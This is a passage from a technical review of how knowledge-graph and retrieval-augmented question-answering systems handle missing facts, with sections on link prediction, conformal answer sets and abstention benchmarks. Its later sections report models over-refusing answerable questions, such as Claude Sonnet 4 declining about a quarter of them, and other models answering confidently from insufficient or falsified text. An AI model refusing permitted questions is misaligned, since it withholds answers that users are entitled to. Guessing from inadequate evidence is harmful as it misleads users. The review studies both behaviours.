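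Simple checks can often distinguish the causes. If the chosen node is an album, the software has probably picked the wrong entity. Running the formal query on the whole store shows whether the subgraph was too small. Listing the relations the graph allows for people shows whether it can record schooling at all. Readers can make these checks only if the system shows the entity, the relations and the extent of the search next to the empty result.

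Models can choose the wrong relations. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, tested this on WebQSP, a standard set of questions from Google's search suggestions with answers in the public graph Freebase. They gave GPT-3.5, an old model, the relations attached to the entity in each question and asked it for a shortlist. Even with the complete graph, the shortlist contained the right first relation for only about 80% of questions. A newer model would probably do better, but the experiment started from the correct entity, so the result excludes errors in identifying the entity.

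### Stored facts that the search misses

Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, recorded what a model does when the retrieved subgraph lacks the answer. Their software built a compact subgraph for each question, with about 16 entities on average for the Freebase questions. The model, Llama 4 Scout, had to name entities from the subgraph or reply "unknown". Besides WebQSP, they used ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), which adds further conditions to WebQSP questions, and PUGG, a set of Polish questions about Wikidata. The results on the test questions were:

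| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph contains a right answer | 63.0% | 39.9% | 47.7% |
| Model abstains when it does not | 39.1% | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| Model abstains when it does | 3.6% | 11.2% | 1.0% |

Including the training and validation questions, the model abstained in 36% to 57% of the cases where the subgraph lacked the answer. In the rest, it named an entity from the subgraph, which was therefore wrong.

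Readers could also easily mistake the abstentions for gaps in the store. Combining the rows of the table shows that 86% to 98% of the "unknown" replies came from questions whose answer the search had missed. The model was usually right that it had too little to go on, but the correct answers were all entities in the full graph, so none of these replies is evidence that the store lacked the answer. A better model might abstain more reliably, but no model can tell from a subgraph alone what the rest of the store contains.

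Sawczyn and colleagues' main contribution is KG-Guard, a small program that flags wrong answers by how they connect to the entities in the question. On WebQSP it caught 81% of the wrong answers, while GPT-5 mini, given the same subgraph and the answering model's reasoning, caught 45%. But with a different answering system, GPT-5 mini did better than KG-Guard on all three tests. When the researchers fed KG-Guard's flags back to the answering model for up to five rounds, the model's F1 score rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that are given. Each round uses the same subgraph, so the loop cannot recover a fact that the search missed.

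Search was also the weak point in El Khatib and Difallah's system. On the complete graph, 84% of its wrong answers on WebQSP and 86% on CWQ occurred because none of the paths it had collected contained a right answer. In the rest, the paths contained a right answer but the model failed to pick it. OrLog, described earlier, had the same problem.

### Deleting facts on purpose

Researchers test real gaps by deleting facts and asking the same questions again. A common procedure comes from Generate-on-Graph (GoG), a 2024 method that also fills gaps from the model's memory. The procedure deletes a fixed share of the crucial facts, which are those on the path from the question's entity to the answer. For the *Inception* question, it might delete the link between Nolan and UCL.

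Which facts disappear matters more than how many. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of evidence, and deleted up to about 30% of that evidence in several ways. The systems received the remaining facts directly, so search errors played no part. These are the changes in F1 for five of the 13 systems:

| System | F1 with all facts | Random facts deleted | Facts near the question's entity deleted | Facts near the answer deleted |
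|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM (trained graph program) | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | −12.1 |
| ReaRev (trained graph program) | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −11.9 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | −7.0 | −3.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −17.0 |

Deleting facts near the answer lowered every system's score, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Deleting other facts around the question's entity did little harm and sometimes helped, presumably because those facts had been distracting. The size of a store is therefore a poor guide to which questions it can support. Having other routes to the answer also matters. For four language models, deleting facts near the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points when the evidence graph was small and 7.4 points when it was large.

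The language models in this test are small and dated. A bigger limitation is the scoring, which counts only correct answers. A system that replied "unknown" whenever its evidence disappeared would lose as many points as one that made up a name each time. MissDiag therefore measures how much systems depend on particular facts, not whether they show that a fact is missing.

BRINK, a 2026 benchmark built on Wikidata, deletes a fact only if the question can still be answered from the facts that remain. For example, it might delete "A is married to B" but keep "B is married to A". Even so, El Khatib and Difallah report that the F1 of one older method, StructGPT, fell from 81 to 40, and that of their own system fell from 71 to 52. Answering "unknown" in this test is too cautious, because the remaining facts imply the answer.

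The answer keys also have gaps. Wang and colleagues cite audits that found annotation errors in the standard datasets. *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example a WebQSP question about which religions people practise in Indonesia. The key lists Catholicism, Hinduism, Protestantism and Islam but omits Buddhism, which Indonesia officially recognises, so a system that correctly included Buddhism would lose points. Small differences between systems on such tests therefore deserve little weight.

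### Filling the gap with a prediction

Explore-over-Graph (XoG), El Khatib and Difallah's system, tries to repair a broken path. Suppose the store has Nolan but no link to any university. XoG proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones: who directed *Inception*, and where did that person study?
2. It adds relations that are common for entities of the same type. Most people in the graph have an "educated at" link, so the model can choose that relation even though Nolan's node lacks it.
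3. An embedding model, the kind of link prediction program described in the previous section, ranks the entities that might be at the other end.
4. The language model discards implausible candidates and continues from those that remain.
5. It checks whether the paths are sufficient to answer the question, and explores further if they aren't.

The second step works well. When GPT-3.5 could choose only among relations already attached to the entity, its shortlist included the right one 80% of the time on the complete graph, 35% after 40% of the crucial facts were deleted, and 11% after 80% were deleted. With the added relations, the rate stayed between 77% and 78%.

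The gain in final answers is smaller. The next table shows the share of questions answered correctly with 40% of the crucial facts deleted. For comparison, it also includes the same model answering from memory without a graph, and XoG on the complete graph.

| Model and test | No graph | Think-on-Graph, 40% deleted | XoG, 40% deleted | XoG, complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1% | 78.6% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
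| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 77.6% |

On the damaged graph, XoG beats Think-on-Graph by 0.6 to 6.8 points and the model answering from memory by 1.9 to 6.0. On WebQSP, Think-on-Graph with the damaged graph does slightly worse than the same model with no graph. A correct answer in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the system found the fact in the store.

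Much of XoG's accuracy comes from its predicted links. With GPT-3.5 and 40% of crucial facts deleted, switching off link prediction lowered its WebQSP score from 77.6% to 62.0%. Yet the paths it produces don't distinguish predictions from records. In El Khatib and Difallah's example, a path runs from "Prince of Wales" to Prince William and then through "spouse" to Catherine. It would look the same whether the marriage was in the store or had been predicted by the embedding model. El Khatib and Difallah call an answer "graph-grounded" when a retrieved path backs it. They credit link prediction with keeping the rate of such answers up as facts disappear, so predicted links appear to count as grounding.

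That makes it harder to see what the store lacks. Safavi and colleagues' test showed that even confident predictions are often false. A path that includes a predicted link is no more certain than that link. If the system marked each step of a path as stored or predicted, the answer could read "Catherine, but the marriage is a prediction".

GoG instead fills gaps by having the language model write the missing fact from memory. In a deletion test, researchers know which facts were removed, so Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, checked GoG's additions against the deleted facts. Using Qwen2.5 7B and 300 questions for each test condition, they found that only 3% to 14% of the added facts matched. Their own method, which searches a text collection for each missing fact and leaves the gap open if it finds no support, reached 15% to 21%. The matching was strict,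 so an added fact could be true and still count as a miss.

Despite this difference, Kang and colleagues detected no difference in the accuracy of the final answers, seemingly because most of the added facts were unnecessary. Between 95% and 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any added fact that lacked support in the text. A system can therefore show a path containing an invented link and still give the right answer, and a test that checks only answers won't detect the invented link.

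Requiring a source for each added fact also has a drawback, because it excludes many correct facts. Of the completions that correctly restored a deleted fact, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage in the text collection. Many facts in a graph come from tables and databases, and no single passage states them. Between 24% and 50% of the facts that Kang and colleagues' method rejected were correct.

### Returning a set of answers

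When a system can't be sure of its search, it could use conformal prediction to return several candidates and guarantee how often they include a right one. This method requires a score for how badly a candidate fits the question and some calibration questions with known answers.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions, and the system gives their right answers these scores, in ascending order:

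0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80.

A developer who accepts an error rate α of 20% now needs a threshold. For n calibration questions, it is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.55. For the *Inception* question, the system scores four candidates: UCL 0.15, London 0.35, English literature 0.50 and Warner Bros. 0.90. It returns the three that score below the threshold.

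This works because, if the new question resembles the nine old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those places it is no higher than 0.55, so the set includes the right answer with a probability of 80%. This holds even if the scoring method is poor, though the sets will then be larger. An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 old questions. With nine, k would be 10, but there are only nine old scores.

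The main assumption is that the new question resembles the calibration questions. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new question in among the calibration questions doesn't change the probabilities. Questions about films can't calibrate a system for questions about medicines, and a threshold may stop being valid when the store or its users change. The 80% is also an average over questions, so, like a good calibration score, it can hide poor results on obscure people. It doesn't mean that this particular set has an 80% chance of being right.

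### Controlling the error of a whole pipeline

Ni and colleagues apply the method to question answering in a system called UAG, which uses three thresholds. While walking through the graph, UAG follows a relation only if its label fits the question and the path so far. It adds an entity to the candidates only if the whole path to it fits the question. Finally, a language model, Llama 3 8B, generates an answer from the paths, and UAG keeps the candidates that are similar enough to that answer.

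Each of the three thresholds can lose the right answer, and if each does so independently for 10% of questions, the pipeline fails for 27%. UAG therefore tries many combinations of the three error rates and tests the complete pipeline with each, a procedure known as Learn Then Test. Suppose the target is an error rate of 20%, and one combination fails on 12 of 100 calibration questions. If its true error rate were 20%, it would fail on 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so it passes a test at the 5% level. Among the combinations that pass, UAG picks the one with the smallest sets.

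The more combinations are tested, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck. With 50 combinations, a standard correction divides the 5% by 50, and a combination then passes only if it fails on at most 8 of the 100 questions. Ni and colleagues' proof requires a correction, but they used a heuristic instead because the standard correction made the sets too large. The proof therefore doesn't cover their reported results. They also calibrated UAG on the questions they had used to train its text-matching program. Its scores are probably better on those questions than on new ones, which violates the assumption of exchangeability.

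In their tests, UAG nevertheless met its targets:

| Test | Permitted error rate | Sets with a right answer | Average number of answers in a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 10% | 92.3% | 68.6 |
| WebQSP | 20% | 83.1% | 17.9 |
| CWQ | 20% | 81.4% | 140 |
| CWQ | 40% | 61.0% | 30.1 |

A set counts as a success if it contains at least one right answer. For the question about Indonesia, UAG returned all four religions in the answer key, along with *The Religion of Java*, which is a book, and "The Language of the Gods", another name for Sanskrit. The guarantee doesn't ensure that a set is complete or free of wrong answers, so a set with Islam and five mistakes would also have satisfied it. A set of 140 candidates hardly narrows down the answer for a reader.

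Lin and colleagues got much worse results when they ran UAG themselves. On CWQ it missed its target at every permitted error rate they tried from 30% to 50%, and at 60% its answer sets averaged 120 answers. They blame the step-by-step thresholds. The first threshold decides which entities the second step can reach, so if it excludes Nolan, no later threshold can recover UCL. The thresholds also depend on all the calibration questions together, so the later scores depend on one another. Testing the complete pipeline should in principle detect these losses, as long as the developer sets the thresholds on one group of questions and tests them on another.

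Their alternative scores each whole path and gives each calibration question a single number, the score of its best path to a right answer. With a permitted error rate of 30%, 76.8% of the sets on WebQSP contained a right answer, with an average of 17.8 answers per set. On CWQ, 76.6% contained a right answer, with an average of 24.0 answers. These sets are much smaller than UAG's in the same tests, but a reader would still have many candidates to check, and nearly a quarter of the sets contain no right answer. Lin and colleagues report no results for error rates below 30%.

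Neither version can return an answer that the search never reached or that the store doesn't have. Suppose a developer calibrates a system to 90% on benchmark questions that all have answers in the store. If the store lacks the answer to one in five of the questions users ask, at best 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the sets will contain a right answer. When the store has no answer, the system may still return a set of ordinary size, filled with plausible wrong candidates.

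## Declining to answer when the retrieved text is not enough

A search nearly always returns something, even when the store has no answer, so another part of the system has to decide whether the retrieved text is enough and decline to answer if it isn't. Most systems leave this decision to the language model that writes the answer.

### What counts as enough

Later studies have largely adopted the definition that Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed. A question Q has sufficient context in a text C if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. Suppose the question is in what year Will Smith married Jada Pinkett, and the right answer is 1997:

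| Retrieved text | Relevant? | Sufficient? | Supports 1997? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both acted in *Ali* | Yes | No | No |
| They married in the late 1990s | Yes | No | Only partly |
| They married in 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They married in 1995 | Yes | Yes | No |
| One page gives 1995, another 1997 | Yes | No | Unclear |

All five texts are relevant, but only two are sufficient. Sufficiency also differs from entailment, since a text entails an answer only if it implies that particular answer. The fourth text doesn't entail 1997, but it is sufficient because a reader could answer the question from it, though wrongly. The definition deliberately allows wrong answers because a running system can judge whether a text provides an answer but doesn't have the right one to compare it with.

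The definition permits some inference. A text that says only that someone lives in Paris is not enough to determine the country, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It is enough if it adds that the person took a train from Paris to Marseille. A text that contradicts itself without showing which version is right is labeled "insufficient", as is a text that lacks the needed information.

Software can apply the definition fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024, matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

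### The 2024 finding

Joren and colleagues found that three models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggested that even unhelpful text may make a model more confident.

These figures alone don't show that retrieval did harm, because they include questions for which the search found the answer, and a model should abstain less on those. If a model abstains on every question without retrieval, any change with retrieval must be a decrease. The better evidence is that every model often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text was insufficient.

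The models also gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient text. Some were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. For others, the model took one step of the reasoning from the text and filled in the rest from its parametric knowledge. Always abstaining when the text is insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals: the model's confidence c in its answer, between 0 and 1, and a label s, which is 1 if a second model judges the text sufficient and 0 if not. A logistic regression turns them into a score:

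score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + d·s)).

As in Platt scaling, the developer fits a, b and d to questions with known answers, and the score estimates the chance that the answer is right. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise.

For illustration, let a = −2, b = 3 and d = 1.5. An answer with confidence 0.8 then scores 0.87 if the text is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't. Here are ten invented questions:

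| Question | Confidence | Text sufficient? | Score | Answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | No | 0.67 | No |
| 3 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.89 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.87 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | No | 0.56 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.83 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.65 | No | 0.49 | No |
| 8 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.79 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.73 | No |
| 10 | 0.40 | No | 0.31 | No |

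If the system answers every question, its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 60%. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers questions 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 and gets them all right, at 50% coverage. Using confidence alone at the same coverage, it would answer the first five questions and get question 2 wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. To reach 80% coverage, it must lower the threshold to about 0.55, and accuracy drops to 75% with either method.

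The right threshold depends on the use. A medical service may prefer 50% coverage, while a quiz app may prefer to answer everything. Anyone comparing two systems needs both coverage and accuracy, because a system can raise its accuracy by refusing the harder questions.

In the real experiments, the gains were modest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the sufficiency label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by just over 5% when the model answered around 70% of the questions. For Gemma 27B on a harder set, the label had no effect because its weight in the regression was zero.

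The method can also hide gaps in the store. A lower threshold lets through question 5, which the model answers correctly although the retrieved text is insufficient. To keep the gap visible, the system would have to mark such answers as unsupported.

### When the answer is missing

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of retrieved text that is relevant but doesn't answer the question. To find out when the director of *Parasite* was born, a system needs one passage naming Bong Joon-ho and another giving his birth year. If the search returns a passage about the film's awards instead of the second one, everything it returns is still about *Parasite*, but the birth year is missing.

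Chen and colleagues tested 12 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters on 300 questions with sufficient text and 300 with insufficient text, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the text lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient text. Size was of limited help. Qwen3 32B refused fewer of the questions with sufficient text than Qwen3 14B did (11.7% versus 27.0%), but it also answered more of those with insufficient text (48.7% versus 40.7%).

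These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so larger and newer ones might do better. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. For 300 of the questions, the answer appeared only on pages created later. One of these questions is how many armour points a horse gets from copper horse armour. The older pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so a search finds plenty of related text but not the answer, which is 4.

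This design avoids the problem with the 2024 figures because it measures abstention only on questions that the wiki can't answer and that, as far as the researchers could establish, the model's training can't answer either. The result was the opposite, with a single retrieval of five passages raising correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations (each a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off). A retrieved list of armours that omits copper apparently makes it easier for a model to detect that the answer is missing.

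More elaborate searching undid part of the gain. When models could judge the passages and request up to two more rounds of retrieval, they correctly abstained less often in 30 of the 40 configurations, and accuracy on the other questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the query and reordering the results also lowered abstention in all 12 models tested that way. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention.

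That last result matches an older one from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, without retrieval. Some questions had false premises, and others lacked necessary details, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Among Llama models, increasing size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention. Training two models to reason step by step lowered abstention by 24% on average, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

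### Searching too much

No search can find out who will be president of the United States in 2075. A model with a search tool may search anyway, and the results may lead it to guess. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of search on nine models, from 3 billion parameters to large ones such as Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

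Hermes3, a 3-billion-parameter model, strongly affects the second average. It fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average. For most models, search added far more correct answers than it lost in abstentions. Search also helped when the results contained evidence that the question had no answer. A store could supply such evidence deliberately by returning a completeness statement with an empty result.

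Questions with several steps cause more trouble. One might ask where the captain of the team that won the 2030 World Cup was born. A captain's birthplace is an ordinary thing to ask about, but no team has won that tournament yet. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that each had one faulty step. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and open models of 27 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason.

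With search, the best model correctly declined to answer 42.9% of the questions. GPT-5.4 dropped from 28.5% without search to 25.2% with it. Across the models, adding search turned between 20.4% and 67.3% of the correct refusals into failures, and corrected between 4.2% and 16.9% of the failures. All the models did worst on questions that left out a necessary detail, getting at most 11.6% of them right.

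The models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and had not been told they could abstain. A well-designed product would probably do better. The results still show that capable models don't reliably abstain on their own, and that a search tool doesn't fix this.

### When the text supports a wrong answer

A passage that gives the wrong year for the Smiths' wedding still counts as sufficient. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduces GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that tests what models do in such cases. It pairs each question in turn with good passages, with related passages that lack the answer, and with a passage that an editing program has changed to support a wrong answer. In one example, the program changed the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of the text the same.

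The three models had between 3.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. With an instruction to abstain if the text was not enough, they answered at most 3% of the questions whose answer was missing. With the altered passage, they answered much more often:

| Model | Single-fact questions | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 43.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 74.3% | 27.9% |
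| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.3% | 19.4% |

About 63% of these answers repeated the false name. Asking the models to reason about the text before answering lowered the average only from 41.6% to 37.8%.

Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure to abstain, but the models arguably did what the instruction asked, since the text was sufficient. They would have needed another source to notice the problem, and their memory was little help, because without any text they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly. Like Li and Song's filter, a model that has a single passage and no independent knowledge cannot distinguish two worlds that look the same.

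One attempted remedy uses the model's memory as the second source. The model answers once with the text and once without it, and the system abstains if the answers conflict and the model is at least moderately confident in the answer from memory. This reduced answers based on false passages to 13.3%, but it also rejected 49.8% of the model's correct answers from good text. The check treats gaps in the model's memory as errors in the text, even though those gaps are the reason for retrieving text.

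A developer who relies on abstention to catch false passages in an uncertain knowledge store will miss most of them. The store can handle them better by showing the reader conflicting versions side by side, or at least by naming the source.

### When the text narrows the answer down

The sentence "They married in the late 1990s" doesn't give the year of the wedding, but it rules out most years. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied this kind of partly informative text in medicine. A graph of drugs and diseases records that lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited disorder of blood fats, but a page may state only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia, the broader family. Each question offered five diseases and an option to say there was not enough information. Some pages named the exact disease, some only its family, and some neither.

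| Model | Declines when the page names neither | Declines when it names only the family | Right among answers given from family-only pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

When the page named the exact disease, between 83.7% and 95.0% of the answers were right.

The columns compare different drugs, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. To correct for this, Rayeed and colleagues compared the model's behaviour on each question with and without the page. After this correction, pages naming only the disease's family still led to 13.8 points less abstention than pages naming neither the disease nor its family, although Qwen2.5 7B showed almost no difference. They also edited pages that named the exact disease. Replacing the disease's name with the family's name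 led to 17.4 points less abstention than deleting the sentence that contained it.

A 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. Telling the models to decline when the page gave only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. The models declined more often on both kinds of page without getting much better at distinguishing them.

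When a retrieved page names only the family a disease belongs to, a partial answer such as "hyperlipidemia, but the source doesn't say which kind" would be more useful to a reader than a guess or a refusal. When Rayeed and colleagues asked questions without offering options, models given such a page never named the exact disease, but between 17.5% and 45.0% of their answers named the family. The benchmark doesn't count these as exact answers.

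A store that records which diseases belong to which family can also list the remaining candidates. Given the right family, the list contained the answer for 98.5% of the facts, with a median of 14 candidates. Finding the right family was much harder, because a page about a drug may also mention side effects and other conditions. When Qwen2.5 7B chose the family from the page, the list contained the answer for only 30.0% of the facts. Picking one disease from the list then gave a correct result in 26.8% of cases, counting any disease the drug treats as correct.

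### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The questions come with their supporting passages either present or removed, and the model must state whether the text is sufficient. If it is, the model quotes the evidence and answers. If not, the model may offer a guess from its own memory, with a warning.

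The scoring works in stages:

1. An output in the wrong format gets 0 points.
2. An output in the right format gets 0.5.
3. A correct judgement about whether the text suffices adds 1. A wrong judgement ends the scoring there.
4. If the text does suffice, the output gets further points for how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference.

A guess from memory gets no extra points, even if it is correct, so a model that claims insufficient text is enough scores 0.5 points, while one that admits the gap scores 1.5. The scheme still favours answering. Let q be the probability that the text suffices and r the average score from the last stage. Claiming that the text suffices scores 0.5 + q(1 + r) on average, and declining scores 0.5 + (1 − q). Claiming therefore scores higher whenever q is greater than 1/(2 + r). If r is 1, the model does best by answering whenever the chance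 that the text suffices is above one third. To get a more cautious model, a developer would have to increase the reward for declining.

The table shows how often two small models responded correctly before and after training, along with results for two rival methods. A correct response is the right answer when the evidence is sufficient and a statement that it is insufficient otherwise.

| Model | Scientific papers: evidence present | Scientific papers: evidence missing | HotpotQA: evidence present | HotpotQA: evidence missing |
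|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, after GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |
| TrustAlign 8B | 9.7% | 97.6% | 22.6% | 88.7% |
| ARENA 8B | 69.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% | 0.0% |

After training, TrustAlign refused to answer almost everything, while ARENA refused almost nothing. GRACE balanced answering and refusing much better, but the Llama model became less likely to abstain correctly on HotpotQA than before training, because it had previously refused too often. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

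Chen and colleagues object to training a model to abstain. If the reward depends on whether answers are right, the model learns to tell which questions it can answer from memory instead of whether the retrieved text is enough. This objection mostly doesn't apply to GRACE, because its reward depends on whether the passages were there. GRACE is still open to the objection that the developer has to repeat the training for every new model.

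Chen and colleagues instead use a separate program that reads the question and the text before the model writes anything. It checks whether the text covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages are sufficient together. When given the same question with sufficient text and with insufficient text, the program scored the sufficient text higher 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model asked for a yes-or-no judgement, reached 78.4%. The comparison favours the program because GPT-6 Luna received half credit whenever it gave the same judgement for both texts.

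Placing the program in front of the 12 models reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%. This is an improvement, but they still answered about half of the cases they should have declined. The program also reduced the share of sufficient cases they answered, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

### Refusing too much

A system that declines when it has the answer hides knowledge just as a bad search does. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, mostly from 2025, on questions about fictional companies and people, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining when the evidence was inadequate (95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English). It also refused 25.9% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer, more than any other model, while GPT-5 refused 6.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because each language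 had only 54 answerable questions. Claude refused eight in Japanese and 20 in English, although the questions were translations of each other.

Retrieval can make a model decline to answer more often. In *MuninAI* (2026), a test of a research assistant, giving Qwen3.6 a fixed set of retrieved abstracts raised its abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9%, and Qwen3.8's from 4.0% to 49.8%. Both models scored worse than they did without retrieval, because they stopped using their own knowledge when the right document was missing. A general assistant loses answers this way, but a system whose answers are supposed to come from the store is right to decline even when the model could have answered from memory.

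*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of the newest models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with abstention as one of the choices. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

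Noticing that an option is missing from a list is a different task from judging retrieved text. A model that doesn't know the answer is also right to abstain, even when the answer is among the options. Still, abstention depended much more on the model than on whether the options included the right answer.

### What "I don't know" reveals

Suppose a system abstains. How likely is it that the answer really was missing from its material? Let m be the share of questions whose answer is missing, h the rate at which the system abstains on those, and f the rate at which it abstains on the others. Bayes' rule gives

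P(missing | abstains) = m·h / (m·h + (1 − m)·f).

Applied to some of the results above, this gives:

| Model and test | h | f | If half the answers are missing | If one in ten is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LIT-RAGBench in English | 93.3% | 9.3% | 91% | 53% |
| Phi-4, Chen and colleagues' test | 60.0% | 18.3% | 77% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LIT-RAGBench in English | 96.7% | 37.0% | 72% | 23% |
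| ChatGPT Astra, Arctic science | 74.1% | 63.0% | 54% | 12% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but the last column applies to any good store. If the store can answer nine questions in ten, even a modest rate of refusing answerable questions accounts for many of the abstentions. At Claude Sonnet 4's rates, more than three-quarters of abstentions would be false alarms. An "I don't know" with no explanation would then be better evidence of the model's caution than of a gap in the store.

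The calculation also treats all gaps alike, but the right response depends on the cause, as it does with an empty search result. The search may have found nothing, the text may have narrowed the answer without settling it, two sources may disagree, or the question may be based on a mistake.

Some replies that sound like abstentions are factual claims. Asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and therefore gives no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because the model had no grounds for it. This mistake is another case of the closed-world assumption. Without retrieval, turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, mostly because they began to deny the premise instead of expressing uncertainty.

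Gemma 4 31B gave a much better reply to the same question. It wrote that the text did not contain the answer and listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and that answering would require information on whether copper armour exists. A reader can check this against the retrieved passages, see that copper is absent, and look for a newer page. If the passages did mention copper armour, the same check would show that the refusal was a mistake.

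When models refuse to answer, they can often explain why. In the *HopRefusalBench* test, Xie and colleagues found that 84.7% to 98.4% of explicit refusals, depending on the model, correctly identified what was wrong with the question. The models' main failing was refusing too rarely.

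## Whether the answer follows the store

A language model connected to a store still has its own memory, so even a correct answer may not come from the store. Asked which film Brad Pitt acted in, a model could copy *Mr and Mrs Smith* from the film database or reproduce it from its training text. Showing the row beside the answer doesn't prove that the answer came from that row, because software can attach a matching row to an answer that came from memory. In that case, the row's probability and source don't apply to the answer.

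### Changing the store on purpose

The direct test is an intervention. The tester changes a fact in a copy of the store, asks the same question again and compares the answers. An answer follows the store if it changes in the way the new entry implies:

| Change to Pitt's row | Answer that follows the store | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Replace *Mr and Mrs Smith* with *Ali* | *Ali* | *Mr and Mrs Smith* |
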